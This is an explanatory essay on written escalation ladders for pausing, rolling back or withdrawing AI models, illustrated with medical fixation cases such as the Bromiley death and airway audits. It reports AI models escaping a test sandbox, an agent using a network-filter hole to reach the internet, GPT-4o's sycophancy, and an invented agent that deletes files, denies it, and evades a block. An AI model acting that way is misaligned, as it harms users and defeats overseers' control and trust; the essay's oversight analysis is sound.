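# Pre-committed escalation ladders for pausing or rolling back AI models

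## What labs can stop, and why stopping may come too late

An escalation ladder is a written sequence of increasingly drastic responses to an emergency, each with a trigger and a person authorized to order it. For a company that develops large AI models (a lab), the mildest response might be to block one kind of request. More drastic responses include restoring an earlier version, withdrawing a model from all users, and halting the training of its successor. The lab writes the ladder before an emergency and commits to following it during one, when it will be reluctant to do so.

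Drastic responses are disruptive and rarely needed, and ordering one means admitting that something has gone wrong. An ordinary fix is easier to try and might work, so the people in charge try one, and when it fails they try another. Each attempt looks sensible on its own while the damage grows. In medicine this is called fixation, which means persisting with a failing plan or diagnosis despite evidence against it.

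Labs have reasons to delay stopping a model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how labs could restrict models already in service, lists customers whose products break, lost revenue, legal claims, and rivals who carry on. It also notes that stopping gets harder the longer a model has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many other businesses depended on either.

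### From training run to user

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. In the first and longest phase of training, the weights are adjusted until the model predicts text well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two later steps. Engineers first train this base model further on good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The lab saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and it can go back only to a version that it has kept and can still run.

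A training halt means stopping a training run, or all runs of a kind, until stated conditions are met. Since a run can restart from its last checkpoint, the lab loses time and the use of its hardware but keeps most of the work. A halt can also be partial. In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and held back its largest run for longer. Smaller runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The security work that accompanied the pause still brought "great cost and delays" to research, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

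Before the public sees a model, the lab's own staff use it, and copies of it write code and run experiments inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release. A lab can stop internal deployment by revoking access or ending the running jobs. Doing so slows the lab's research, though customers notice nothing.

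Before releasing a model, a lab runs automated tests, has experienced staff try the model, checks its safety and gives it to a small number of users. The public then reaches it through an app such as ChatGPT, or through a programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products. In both cases the lab can keep the weights on computers it controls, so every request passes through those computers. The lab can therefore order a rollback, which replaces the model in service with an earlier version; a capability withdrawal, which removes a function, a tool or one class of users' access while the model stays in service; or a full withdrawal, which takes the model out of service for everyone.

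None of these measures can recall an answer the model has already given. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that once a user has received instructions for making a pathogen, the potential damage is done. Labs also cannot switch off a stolen copy of the weights, and a developer cannot withdraw weights it has published for anyone to download. To prevent dangers of this sort, a stop has to come before the release or the theft.

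### Where the time goes

According to OpenAI's account of its 2025 rollback, the company began sending out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked it. After the launch, staff watched the model for two days, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they ordered a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

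The change to the system prompt is a weak example of fixation, because the rollback followed within a day. The weekend OpenAI spent watching the model matters more. Its release process had no test for sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), so there was no agreed result that would require someone to act.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on September 20, 2026. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) was working in a training sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet. It used a hole in the network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff shut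 it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and had resumed it by late October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A month before this incident, OpenAI had published a rule that staff should pause an activity if it triggers one of the most serious alerts and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had kept to that limit here, the run would have ended about two hours sooner.

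Part of the September delay was technical, and OpenAI has since worked on that problem. In November it announced *Control Room*, a central system that can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, research jobs lose access to the models by default, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company told reporters that its public services run on a more centralised setup, which it can already take offline.

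The 35 seconds start only after the decision. A monitoring model pauses the job automatically for some alerts, but people decide on the rest, and a faster switch does not shorten the time they take.

### The parts of a ladder

A ladder is meant to shorten that interval. Each rung pairs a response with a written trigger, an observable condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act or to decide within a set time. The lab also settles who has the authority to order the response and who stands in when that person is unavailable. Staff rehearse the response to find out whether the old version still runs and how long the change takes. Finally, the lab sets the conditions that must hold before the model returns or training restarts, and names the person who checks them.

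O'Brien and colleagues sketched one such rung for biological weapons. The trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The lab then calls an emergency meeting and decides to limit the model to customers whose safety depends on it. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the lab has fixed the vulnerability. They left each company to decide how to divide the authority.

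The main benefit of writing down an escalation ladder is that the lab decides beforehand how much evidence is enough to act. It can weigh the consequences of stopping and of carrying on during a quiet month, so that staff only have to check whether they have that much evidence during an incident. People who set the standard in the middle of an emergency, with a large customer on the phone and a fix nearly ready, will be tempted to keep waiting for slightly more proof. OpenAI's 30-minute rule goes further. Staff can pause a job without showing that the danger is real, but they must show that the alert is false to let the job continue.

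Deciding in advance is risky because the people who write a trigger know less about the emergency than the people who will live through it. A trigger may cause a false stop, which is a pause, rollback or withdrawal ordered for a danger that proves not to exist. It may also fail to fire in an emergency that nobody imagined. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommended that staff keep a way to order a stop by hand when no trigger has fired. They also warned that frequent false alarms lead people to assume every alert is false. Both points suggest treating the ladder as a minimum, so that anyone with the authority may stop earlier than it requires without special justification but needs one to stop later.

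### An invented example

Suppose a lab with no escalation ladder releases an update at 09:00 to a model that works as an agent on customers' computers. At 11:00 a customer complains that the agent deleted a folder of backups to free disk space, then reported that it had deleted nothing. By 12:30 two more customers have described the same behavior. An engineer suspects a phrase in the system prompt and rewrites it by 14:00. The complaints stop, and the team stops worrying.

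At 16:30 the deletions start again. The product manager asks for a filter that blocks the delete command, and it goes live at 19:00. By 21:00 the agent is overwriting files with blank ones instead. Someone on the evening call suggests a rollback, but nobody is sure who may order one. The vice-president who probably could is on a flight, and a big customer launched a product on the new version that morning. The people on the call agree to look at the overnight figures.

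By 09:00 on Wednesday there are 140 complaints. The vice-president orders the rollback at 10:00. Engineers then discover that the old version cannot read the conversation records the new one has saved, and they don't finish moving customers back to the old version until 16:00, 29 hours after the first complaint.

The same lab could have a ladder triggered by three confirmed reports in one day of the agent destroying data without permission. Within 30 minutes of the third report, the duty officer must remove the agent's ability to change files. If the engineers have not found the cause two hours after that, she must roll the model back. She needs no one's approval for either step.

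The third report comes in at 12:30, and by 12:50 the agent can no longer change files. The engineers suspect the system prompt, as before, and try their rewrite on a test copy. At 14:50 they still cannot explain the deletions, so the duty officer orders the rollback. The team solved the problem with the conversation records when it practised the rollback in the spring. By 15:30 the old version is serving everyone, four and a half hours after the first complaint. The update will return only after the engineers repeat the failed tasks without losing a file and a reviewer from outside the product team agrees.

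The engineers in this version are equally skilled and begin with the same wrong guess, but they have a deadline for testing it, and the agent can't access customers' files while they do. At 12:50, customers whose agents had behaved well still lose a function they paid for. If all three reports had come from one faulty plug-in, this would have been a false stop, and the lab accepted that risk when it set the threshold at three reports.

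### Frontier safety policies

Labs already publish frontier safety policies, which resemble the upper part of a ladder. These policies set out which model capabilities require which safeguards, and when the lab will stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the policies rest on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind has a similar scheme of "Critical Capability Levels". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced its third version. Nine of the twelve policies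 contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. After that count, in February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, softened its earlier commitment to pause development (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). California law now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework of this kind.

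These policies mostly concern what a model can do, which a lab can measure in planned tests over several weeks. OpenAI went through that process with its model Astra in the summer of 2026 and delayed parts of the model's development and release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. For emergencies like the one on September 20, which leave no time for such a review, labs have incident response plans that they largely keep private. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises the company's plan: staff detect an incident, judge how severe it is, alert the right teams, contain the damage, look for the cause and report to the authorities where the law requires it. The summary sets no trigger or deadline for a rollback.

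### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Labs have made few decisions about pausing or rolling back models, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the labs' own accounts. Medicine has a longer record of comparable decisions. In rare emergencies the only remaining treatment is drastic, and decades of case reviews trace what the staff knew and when they acted.

Medicine also has procedures for stopping something that many people want to continue. O'Brien and colleagues cited the Covid-19 vaccine trials that AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each paused after a participant fell ill. The investigator must report such an illness to the company, which passes the report to the regulator and to an independent safety board. Either the company or the board can pause the trial before anyone knows whether the vaccine caused the illness. The board then investigates and recommends whether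 to restart, and regulators review its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. A lab deciding whether to pause a model is in a fairly similar position, because the warning is ambiguous and a pause delays a product that may be harmless.

One emergency in anaesthesia shows how dangerous hesitation can be. Sometimes every ordinary way of getting oxygen into an anaesthetised patient fails, which anaesthetists call "can't intubate, can't oxygenate", or CICO. The last resort is an emergency front-of-neck airway, which is a cut through the front of the neck into the windpipe. Many anaesthetists will never have to make this cut on a living patient, but anyone who does has only minutes before the patient's brain is damaged. The comparison with a lab is imperfect because everyone in the room can see the patient's oxygen level on a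 screen, whereas people at a lab may argue for days about whether they have an emergency at all. The cut also injures only the patient it may save, while fully withdrawing a model takes a working service away from many people whom the model never harmed.

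## How fixation delays emergency airway surgery

General anaesthesia weakens or stops a patient's breathing, so the anaesthetist has to get oxygen into the lungs. They can press a mask over the face, place a supraglottic airway (a device that sits in the throat above the voice box), or intubate, which means passing a tube through the voice box into the windpipe. Intubation fails in roughly one in 1,000 to 2,000 routine cases, according to the review *Airway Management*, but this may do little harm if oxygen still gets in another way. In a "can't intubate, can't oxygenate" (CICO) emergency, none of these methods gets enough oxygen into the lungs. The review reports that CICO occurs in about one in 5,000 to 10,000 cases, and perhaps one in 200 in emergency departments.

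The first minutes look much like any other difficult start to an operation. A patient who has stopped breathing lives on the oxygen left in the lungs and blood. A healthy person who breathed pure oxygen beforehand has several minutes' supply, and an obese patient has less. During this time the anaesthetist might reposition the head, give more muscle relaxant or try a different size of device, and any of these may work. If none does, the supply runs out and the oxygen saturation, a measure of how much oxygen the blood is carrying, falls steeply. Staff treat anything below 90% as critical. At much lower levels the brain can suffer permanent damage within minutes, and eventually the heart stops.

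An emergency front-of-neck airway bypasses the throat. The doctor feels for a thin membrane between two cartilages just below the Adam's apple and makes a hole in it. In the needle technique, the doctor uses a needle to guide a narrow plastic tube (a cannula) through the membrane, then forces oxygen through the tube. In the surgical technique, the doctor cuts the membrane with a scalpel and inserts a wider tube.

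Anaesthetists have reason to dread emergency airway surgery. The patient may have come in for something minor, and the doctor must cut into the neck when one more attempt through the mouth and throat might still succeed. The surgery may also fail. *Recent trends in airway management* reports that even experienced anaesthetists and surgeons have a low success rate in rescuing patients in a "can't intubate, can't oxygenate" (CICO) emergency.

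### The death of Elaine Bromiley

On 29 March 2005, Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old, went to a private clinic for routine sinus surgery. After her death, her husband Martin, an airline pilot, asked for an independent review, and the clinic commissioned one on terms that ruled out assigning blame. *Independent Review on the Care Given to Mrs Elaine Bromiley* (Harmer, 2005) describes what the doctors did. Martin Bromiley later added a timeline using evidence from the inquest, and wrote about the case in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2017).

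The anaesthetist gave the drugs at 08:35 and tried to insert a laryngeal mask, a common supraglottic airway, but the patient's jaw was too tense. He gave more drugs and tried other sizes. By 08:39 her saturation had fallen to 40%. Two minutes later he called for help, and a second consultant anaesthetist, the surgeon and several other staff came in. The first attempt at intubation, at around 08:43 according to Campbell's *Accidents will happen* (2016), failed because the anaesthetist could not see the larynx. By 08:45 everything the doctors had tried had failed, and the existing guidelines for this situation left surgical access to the windpipe as the only option.

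The three consultants tried for another 15 minutes to intubate her with different instruments. At 09:00 they inserted a modified laryngeal mask and her condition stabilised briefly, but then her oxygen saturation fell again for ten minutes. At 09:10 they abandoned the operation, handed her to the recovery staff to wake up naturally, and went back to their operating lists. She never woke, and she died 13 days later.

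The team had the skill and equipment to open the windpipe. The first anaesthetist had more than 16 years' experience, and the ear, nose and throat surgeon had more than 30. Harmer wrote that the procedure would have been "very easy" with this mix of skills.

Several nursing staff understood the situation while the consultants were still trying to intubate. The senior assistant sent a colleague for the tracheostomy set, the instruments for opening the windpipe. The colleague announced that it was available, but the doctors never used it. Another nurse saw Bromiley's colour and arranged a bed in intensive care, then cancelled it after seeing how the doctors reacted. According to evidence at the inquest, the staff knew what needed to happen but "didn't know how to broach the subject".

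Accounts differ on why these preparations did not change the plan. Campbell writes that the consultants considered both steps over-reactions. Martin Bromiley suggests that, under stress, they may not have realised that the nurse with the set was there. The trouble lay in their judgement or her rank if they heard her and dismissed her, but if they never heard her, she needed a more forceful way to get their attention. She had also said only that the set was available, not that it was time to use it. The OpenAI testers who felt in April 2025 that the new GPT-4o was slightly off were in a similar position, because they had a worry but no rule for turning it into a decision.

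It was also unclear who should have made the decision. Team members disagreed about who had been in charge, and the lead anaesthetist said he had "lost control".

Harmer could not interview the surgeon, and he wrote that nobody could know for certain whether better management would have changed the outcome. The coroner concluded that the doctors should have considered a surgical airway and performed one.

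### The British audits

One death cannot show how common this pattern is. The Royal College of Anaesthetists and the Difficult Airway Society collected a larger set of cases in their Fourth National Audit Project (NAP4). For a year from September 2008, local reporters covering 309 National Health Service hospitals submitted cases where airway problems had led to death, brain damage, an emergency surgical airway, or an unplanned or longer stay in intensive care. An expert panel examined each case. *Major complications of airway management in the UK* (Cook, Woodall and colleagues, 2011) reports 184 cases that met the criteria: 133 during anaesthesia, 36 in intensive care and 15 in emergency departments. Thirty-eight patients died because of the airway problem. In the 51 cases outside anaesthesia, the panel rated the airway management as good in six, mixed in 24 and poor in 20.

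Many cases followed the same course as Bromiley's. In the audit's full report, *Major complications of airway management in the United Kingdom*, Cook, Woodall and Frerk (2011) found that doctors often repeated a difficult intubation several times, and that the patient regularly deteriorated into CICO. They noted that the need to change approach after a technique fails was already well recognised, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the repetition. They also found that some teams had no structured plan for a failed first approach, and that their patients generally did badly.

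The needle technique failed in about 60% of emergencies, while the surgical technique almost always succeeded. In intensive care and emergency departments, the needle failed in six of eight attempts. Cook, Woodall and Frerk could not settle on a root cause for the failures, because equipment, training and technique all contributed.

Oglesby and Cook, in *Airway and respiratory complications associated with perioperative cardiac arrest*, point out that surgeons did the surgical airways in NAP4, often while an anaesthetist kept the patient supplied with oxygen, and that some of these operations took up to an hour. Anaesthetists mostly used the needle, often when the patient was about to die. The difference in results therefore reflects the patient's condition as well as the technique. The figures still suggest that some reluctance was sound judgement, because the needle failed more often than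 it worked and some anaesthetists were trained in no other last resort.

Oglesby and Cook were writing about a later audit, NAP7, which covered cardiac arrests around the time of surgery. From its survey of ordinary anaesthetic practice, they estimated that CICO or a front-of-neck airway occurs once in 8,370 cases. An anaesthetist who gave 500 general anaesthetics a year would see one about every 17 years. The estimate rests on about two events, so it is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 2,296 to one in 30,519.

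Among the 881 cardiac arrests reported to NAP7, only six patients had a front-of-neck airway, compared with 58 in NAP4. Oglesby and Cook think the procedure has become much rarer and that airway management has probably become safer. But the audits had different entry rules. If a doctor opened a patient's windpipe in time to prevent cardiac arrest, the case would have counted in NAP4 but not in NAP7.

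### American malpractice claims

Researchers in the United States have studied the same problem through closed claims, which are malpractice cases that insurers have resolved. Peterson, Domino and colleagues (2005), in *Management of the Difficult Airway*, examined 179 claims from 1985 to 1999. Joffe and colleagues (2019), in *Management of Difficult Tracheal Intubation*, compared 102 claims from 2000 to 2012 with 93 from 1993 to 1999 to see whether newer guidelines and devices had helped. Outcomes in the later claims were still poor.

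Their figures are the best available count of late decisions. CICO occurred in 80 of the claims, and the reviewers found that the surgical airway came late in 31 of those (39%). They judged the airway management inappropriate in 71 of the 97 claims with enough information to assess. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 to 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

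Delay was therefore common but far from universal. The reviewers did not find a late surgical airway in the other 49 CICO cases, though these still led to claims. Some of these emergencies go badly even when nobody hesitates. Smith, who summarised the study for emergency doctors, notes that reviewers found no failure of judgement in 23% of cases. Smith also reports that planning for CICO was worse in elective operations than in emergencies, probably because the staff felt safe.

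The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Airway Safety in the OR and Beyond* reports that publications on the "difficult airway" rose from 79 in 1990 to more than 450 in 2024, but claims over difficult intubation did not fall. However, more recent claims involved sicker patients, and a count of claims does not show how many intubations went well.

### Why skilled people keep trying

In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, who studied how people control complex systems, described three patterns of fixation. *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) illustrates two of them with deaths in hospital. In "this and only this", a team considers only one explanation or solution. One group of doctors could not get air into a patient's lungs through a breathing tube and blamed a spasm of the airways. They never considered that the tube might have kinked, and the patient died.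 In "everything but this", a team considers many possibilities but misses the right one. An eight-year-old boy's heart stopped after he received a feeding solution with ten times the prescribed potassium, and the people trying to revive him did not think of potassium. In "everything is okay", people don't notice that they have a problem.

The attempts to intubate Elaine Bromiley fit the "this and only this" type of fixation. The decision to send her to the recovery room after more than 20 minutes of severe oxygen shortage looks closer to "everything is okay".

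Psychologists can produce fixation in a laboratory with insight problems, which are puzzles where the obvious approach fails and the solver has to see the problem differently. A well-known example is to join nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pen. Most people fail because they keep the lines inside the square. Fioratou, Flin and Glavin (2010), in *No simple fix for fixation errors*, ran a series of experiments on one such problem and applied the results to anaesthesia. This is better evidence than a case review, because the experimenter knows the solution in advance and can watch people miss it. But solving a puzzle doesn't involve a dying patient, colleagues or the fear of being wrong, so the experiments show that fixation is real but not how much of the delay in an operating theatre it causes.

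The other explanations are less well supported. Harmer wrote that the doctors treating Bromiley "appeared to become oblivious to the passing of time", which is an inference from how long they continued. The Difficult Airway Society's *Human Factors in Airway Management*, a one-page summary for hospitals, lists poor awareness of time and of the number of attempts among the causes of failure. The reasons it gives for starting a front-of-neck airway late include optimism and a tendency to look for evidence that the current plan is working. It cites no studies for these claims. They are plausible, but they come mainly from clinicians reflecting on cases.

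Doctors who hope the next attempt will work are sometimes right. Oglesby and Cook describe a young child who could not be intubated at first and for whom a rescue technique also failed. The third attempt at intubation, using an instrument with a video camera, succeeded. A doctor who has seen this happen has learned that trying again can work.

There is direct testimony that hierarchy can delay emergency airway surgery, since staff in the Bromiley case said they had not known how to raise the subject. That testimony comes from one operating theatre. It explains why the nurses did not press the point, but not why two consultant anaesthetists and a consultant surgeon, who had the authority to act, failed to think of surgery themselves.

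Fear of the procedure is the hardest explanation to test, because case reviews rarely record what a doctor was afraid of. Fear also does little to explain another death. Cook, Woodall and Frerk quote a 2010 inquiry into the death of a man who had been anaesthetised for a broken fingertip. When his airway became difficult, the doctors could have stopped and let him wake up. The sheriff who led the inquiry found that none of the three experienced anaesthetists present had considered this. The patient died of a perforated lung, a complication of the anaesthetic. Waking a patient involves no scalpel, so dread of a gruesome procedure cannot explain why they overlooked it, but fixation on finishing the task can. For a lab, this suggests that making the drastic steps less frightening would not be enough, because people absorbed in fixing a problem may also overlook the mild ones.

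### What the case reviews leave out

Everyone who reviews such a case knows how it ended, and Woods and Richard Cook warn in *Perspectives on Human Error* that this knowledge makes it easy to blame a person for what a combination of circumstances produced. In one of their examples, from 1796, the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the discrepancy and found systematic causes. The anaesthetist in the Bromiley case picked up each new instrument without knowing, as a reader does, that every attempt between 08:45 and 09:00 would fail.

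This objection does not apply to all of the evidence. The guidelines for CICO existed before the operation, so Harmer could compare the doctors' actions with a standard that did not depend on the outcome. Staff in the room fetched the tracheostomy set while Bromiley was still on the table, so someone could see the need without knowing the outcome. The surprise they later expressed to Harmer is weaker evidence, because by then they knew she had died.

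Martin Bromiley writes in HindSight that clinicians who read about his wife's case nearly always say they would have acted differently, yet most of them do much the same when they face a similar emergency in a simulator. He gives no figures. If he is right, critics judge the original team too harshly, but the delay is also not just an illusion of hindsight, since other clinicians repeat it.

The missing cases are a more serious problem. *Current Difficult Airway Management Not Good* notes that closed claims concern events in which harm occurred. Suppose that in 100 emergencies the anaesthetist makes one more attempt at intubation, and 90 of the attempts work. Those patients wake up with sore throats and don't file claims. Reviewers see only the other ten cases, where the extra attempt always ended in disaster. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Cook, Woodall and Frerk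 estimated that NAP4 may have captured as few as one in four of the cases it was meant to include, and it was never meant to include attempts that worked without lasting trouble.

NAP4's entry rules also make surgery look better in comparison with continued attempts at intubation. An emergency surgical airway qualified for the audit even if the patient recovered fully, but a late, successful intubation qualified only if the patient died, suffered brain damage or needed unplanned intensive care. The audit therefore includes cases where surgery saved lives but few where persisting with intubation worked.

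*Supraglottic jet oxygenation and ventilation saved a patient* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2016) describes a CICO emergency that doctors resolved without surgery by blowing jets of oxygen in through the patient's nose. A rule requiring an immediate cut would have ruled out this treatment. *Difficult Airway Management Algorithm in Emergency Medicine* (Sudrial, Birlouez and colleagues, 2010) reports a case outside hospital in which the team went through several devices in 20 minutes. They dropped each failed device after two attempts of no more than two minutes each, and when the rescue devices also failed, they restored the patient's oxygen with a cannula through the neck. Doctors tend to write up their successes, so these two reports can't show how often either approach works. Still, the team in the second case tried almost everything a fixated team might have tried, but differed in limiting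 each attempt.

Further attempts are also likely to work less well than earlier ones, for a reason that does not depend on how any particular case ended. Oglesby and Cook note that when one airway technique fails, the others become less likely to work than usual, because the problem that made the first fail may also affect the next. An anaesthetist who relies on the usual success rate will therefore be too hopeful by the third or fourth attempt, and the patient has less oxygen left each time. The same reasoning applies to the front-of-neck airway, which is harder in an obese patient, so it is a reason to decide earlier but no guarantee that the cut will work.

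This evidence doesn't show how long a doctor should persist. Researchers would need records of emergencies that never reached a coroner or an insurer as well as those that did, and hospitals have mostly not kept them. An AI lab could keep such records from the start by logging the time, reason and result whenever staff consider a rollback but decide to try another fix, including when the fix works.

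## Hospital rules for escalating, and whether they work

Hospitals have tried to shorten these delays with written rules. A rule may set the order of treatments and how many times each may be tried, set a deadline, or specify a score at which a nurse must call for help. The rules for a failed intubation come closest to an escalation ladder.

### Four plans for a failed intubation

The *Difficult Airway Society 2025 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult tracheal intubation* (2025) are the current British rules for adults who unexpectedly prove hard to intubate. The team works through four plans in a fixed order. In Plan A, the doctor tries to intubate. In Plan B, the doctor inserts a supraglottic airway to deliver oxygen. In Plan C, the team uses a face mask, and in Plan D, it creates an emergency front-of-neck airway.

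Plan A allows three attempts to insert the breathing tube, plus one by a more experienced colleague ("3+1"). The Difficult Airway Society treats further attempts as a sign of fixation. It also wants assistants to prompt the doctor to change something each time. *Difficult Airway Management in the Intensive Care Unit*, a review of several such schemes, lists repositioning the patient, adding a bougie (a thin, flexible guide for the tube) and switching to a video laryngoscope as possible changes. The review also advises calling for help after the first failure.

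When a plan fails, someone declares it aloud. *DAS AirDrills* (Madden, Morley and Dua, 2025), a guide to practising the new rules, has teams rehearse two declarations. After "failed intubation declared", the team stops trying to intubate and moves to Plan B. After "can't intubate, can't oxygenate", it moves to Plan D. Everyone in the room, including an assistant who would hesitate to correct a consultant, learns at the same moment which step of the ladder they are on.

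The team checks whether the supraglottic airway works by measuring carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. If it does, the immediate danger has passed and they can consider waking the patient. The Society lists failure to do so among the common errors. If it doesn't work, they try the face mask, ideally with two people, and check that the muscle relaxant has taken full effect. If that fails too, someone declares CICO and a doctor cuts into the patient's neck to open an airway. *Airway Management in the ICU and Emergency Department in Resource-Limited Settings* reports that the usual method uses a scalpel and a bougie rather than the needle, which often failed in the British audit.

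The Society also recommends standard triggers for preparing for Plan D before the team decides to carry it out. An assistant can open the instruments while the doctor is still trying the face mask, and if the mask works, the team has wasted only a sterile pack. Deciding to prepare is much easier than deciding to cut, and having the instruments ready removes one reason to wait. A lab could likewise load an older model onto spare machines before anyone has decided on a rollback.

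A group of twelve wrote the guidelines in 65 meetings over three years. They included 1,241 papers in a systematic review, then ran a three-round Delphi process, in which experts rate each proposed recommendation, see the others' ratings and rate it again. Twenty outside experts advised on the front-of-neck airway, and the Society's members and 16 international experts gave feedback. The group describes its 65 recommendations as evidence-based expert consensus.

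Plan D has to rest mostly on consensus, because CICO is rare and usually comes without warning, and no researcher could ethically assign half of the patients to a late cut. The limit on attempts is also partly a judgement, because a trial comparing three attempts with two or four would face similar problems. But even if the limit is slightly arbitrary, a team that has one knows when it has passed it. The guidelines group puts its main emphasis on making the first attempt succeed.

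### A four-minute deadline

Counting attempts works when each attempt has a clear end. Resuscitation during a cardiac arrest is continuous, so doctors treating pregnant women use elapsed time to decide when to deliver the baby. Late in pregnancy, the womb presses on the large vein that returns blood to the heart, so chest compressions move less blood. Delivering the baby relieves the pressure and may save the mother as well as the child.

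In 1986 the obstetrician Vern Katz and colleagues proposed that if a pregnant woman's heart stops and has not restarted after four minutes, doctors should begin a caesarean, so that the baby is delivered by the fifth. They chose that time because the brain starts to suffer lasting damage after a few minutes without blood. Resuscitation guidelines later adopted the rule. Doctors can apply it by tracking the time, without first agreeing that resuscitation has failed.

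But doctors usually miss the deadline. Sharon Einav and colleagues reviewed published cases in 2012 and found that delivery came about 17 minutes after the arrest on average, and that only four deliveries met the four-minute limit. Published cases may not be typical, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Part of the delay is probably practical, because a team that waits until the fourth minute to send for a surgeon and a scalpel will miss the deadline. A time trigger can settle when to act, but the people and equipment have to be ready before then.

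### Early warning scores

Both rules start from an obvious emergency. On an ordinary ward, a patient may get worse over several hours while the nurse has many other patients. Early warning scores combine routine measurements into one number that shows when a patient needs attention.

British hospitals use the second version of the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS2. A reading in the normal range scores 0, and readings further from it score up to 3. The table applies the points in the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017) to an invented patient two days after bowel surgery.

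| Measurement | 08:00 | Points | 12:00 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 | 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% | 0 | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 124 | 0 | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 94 | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.6°C | 0 | 38.4°C | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1** | | **6** |

None of the noon readings is alarming on its own, and a busy nurse could explain each of them away, but the total is harder to ignore. For a score of 1 to 4, the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) requires measurements at least every four to six hours and lets the nurse decide whether to involve anyone else. At 5, the nurse must immediately tell the doctors responsible for the patient, request an urgent assessment by someone trained in acute illness, and repeat the measurements at least hourly.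 Further guidance from the College calls for an urgent assessment within 30 minutes, and a senior review within 60 if the patient has not improved.

Suppose that by 13:00 this patient needs extra oxygen to keep her saturation at 95%. The oxygen adds 2 points, which takes her score to 8. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills must assess her, and staff monitor her continuously. One very abnormal reading also triggers a response, even if the total is low. New confusion alone scores 3, for example, and the nurse must then inform the doctors.

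Such scores are fairly good at picking out patients in danger. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) summarised 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. When a patient who died within 24 hours is compared with one who did not, NEWS in emergency departments ranks the first as sicker about 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, the scores' accuracy in predicting admission to intensive care is roughly 70 to 75%. It remained uncertain whether using the scores improves patients' outcomes.

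### Who may call for help

Hospitals pair the score with a rapid response system, in which set warning signs entitle ward staff to summon an emergency team. *Failure To Rescue*, a review for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dates these systems to the mid-1990s. They let a nurse who sees a warning sign bring specialists to the bedside without first persuading the patient's own doctor that the problem is serious.

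Staff sometimes fail to call for help because they miss a warning sign, often because nobody took or recorded the measurement. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) found this problem in a review of 31 studies. In other cases, staff see the sign but nobody calls. Better monitoring helps staff notice signs but may do nothing to make them call.

Australian researchers tested the whole arrangement in the MERIT trial, which randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce an emergency team and 11 to carry on as before (MERIT study investigators, 2005, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*). The trial included two months of baseline measurements, four months of teaching staff about the new system, and six months with the system running, according to a later analysis, *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*.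 Staff could call the team for a threatened airway, for breathing, pulse or blood pressure outside set limits, for a sudden fall in consciousness, for repeated or prolonged seizures, or because they were seriously worried about a patient.

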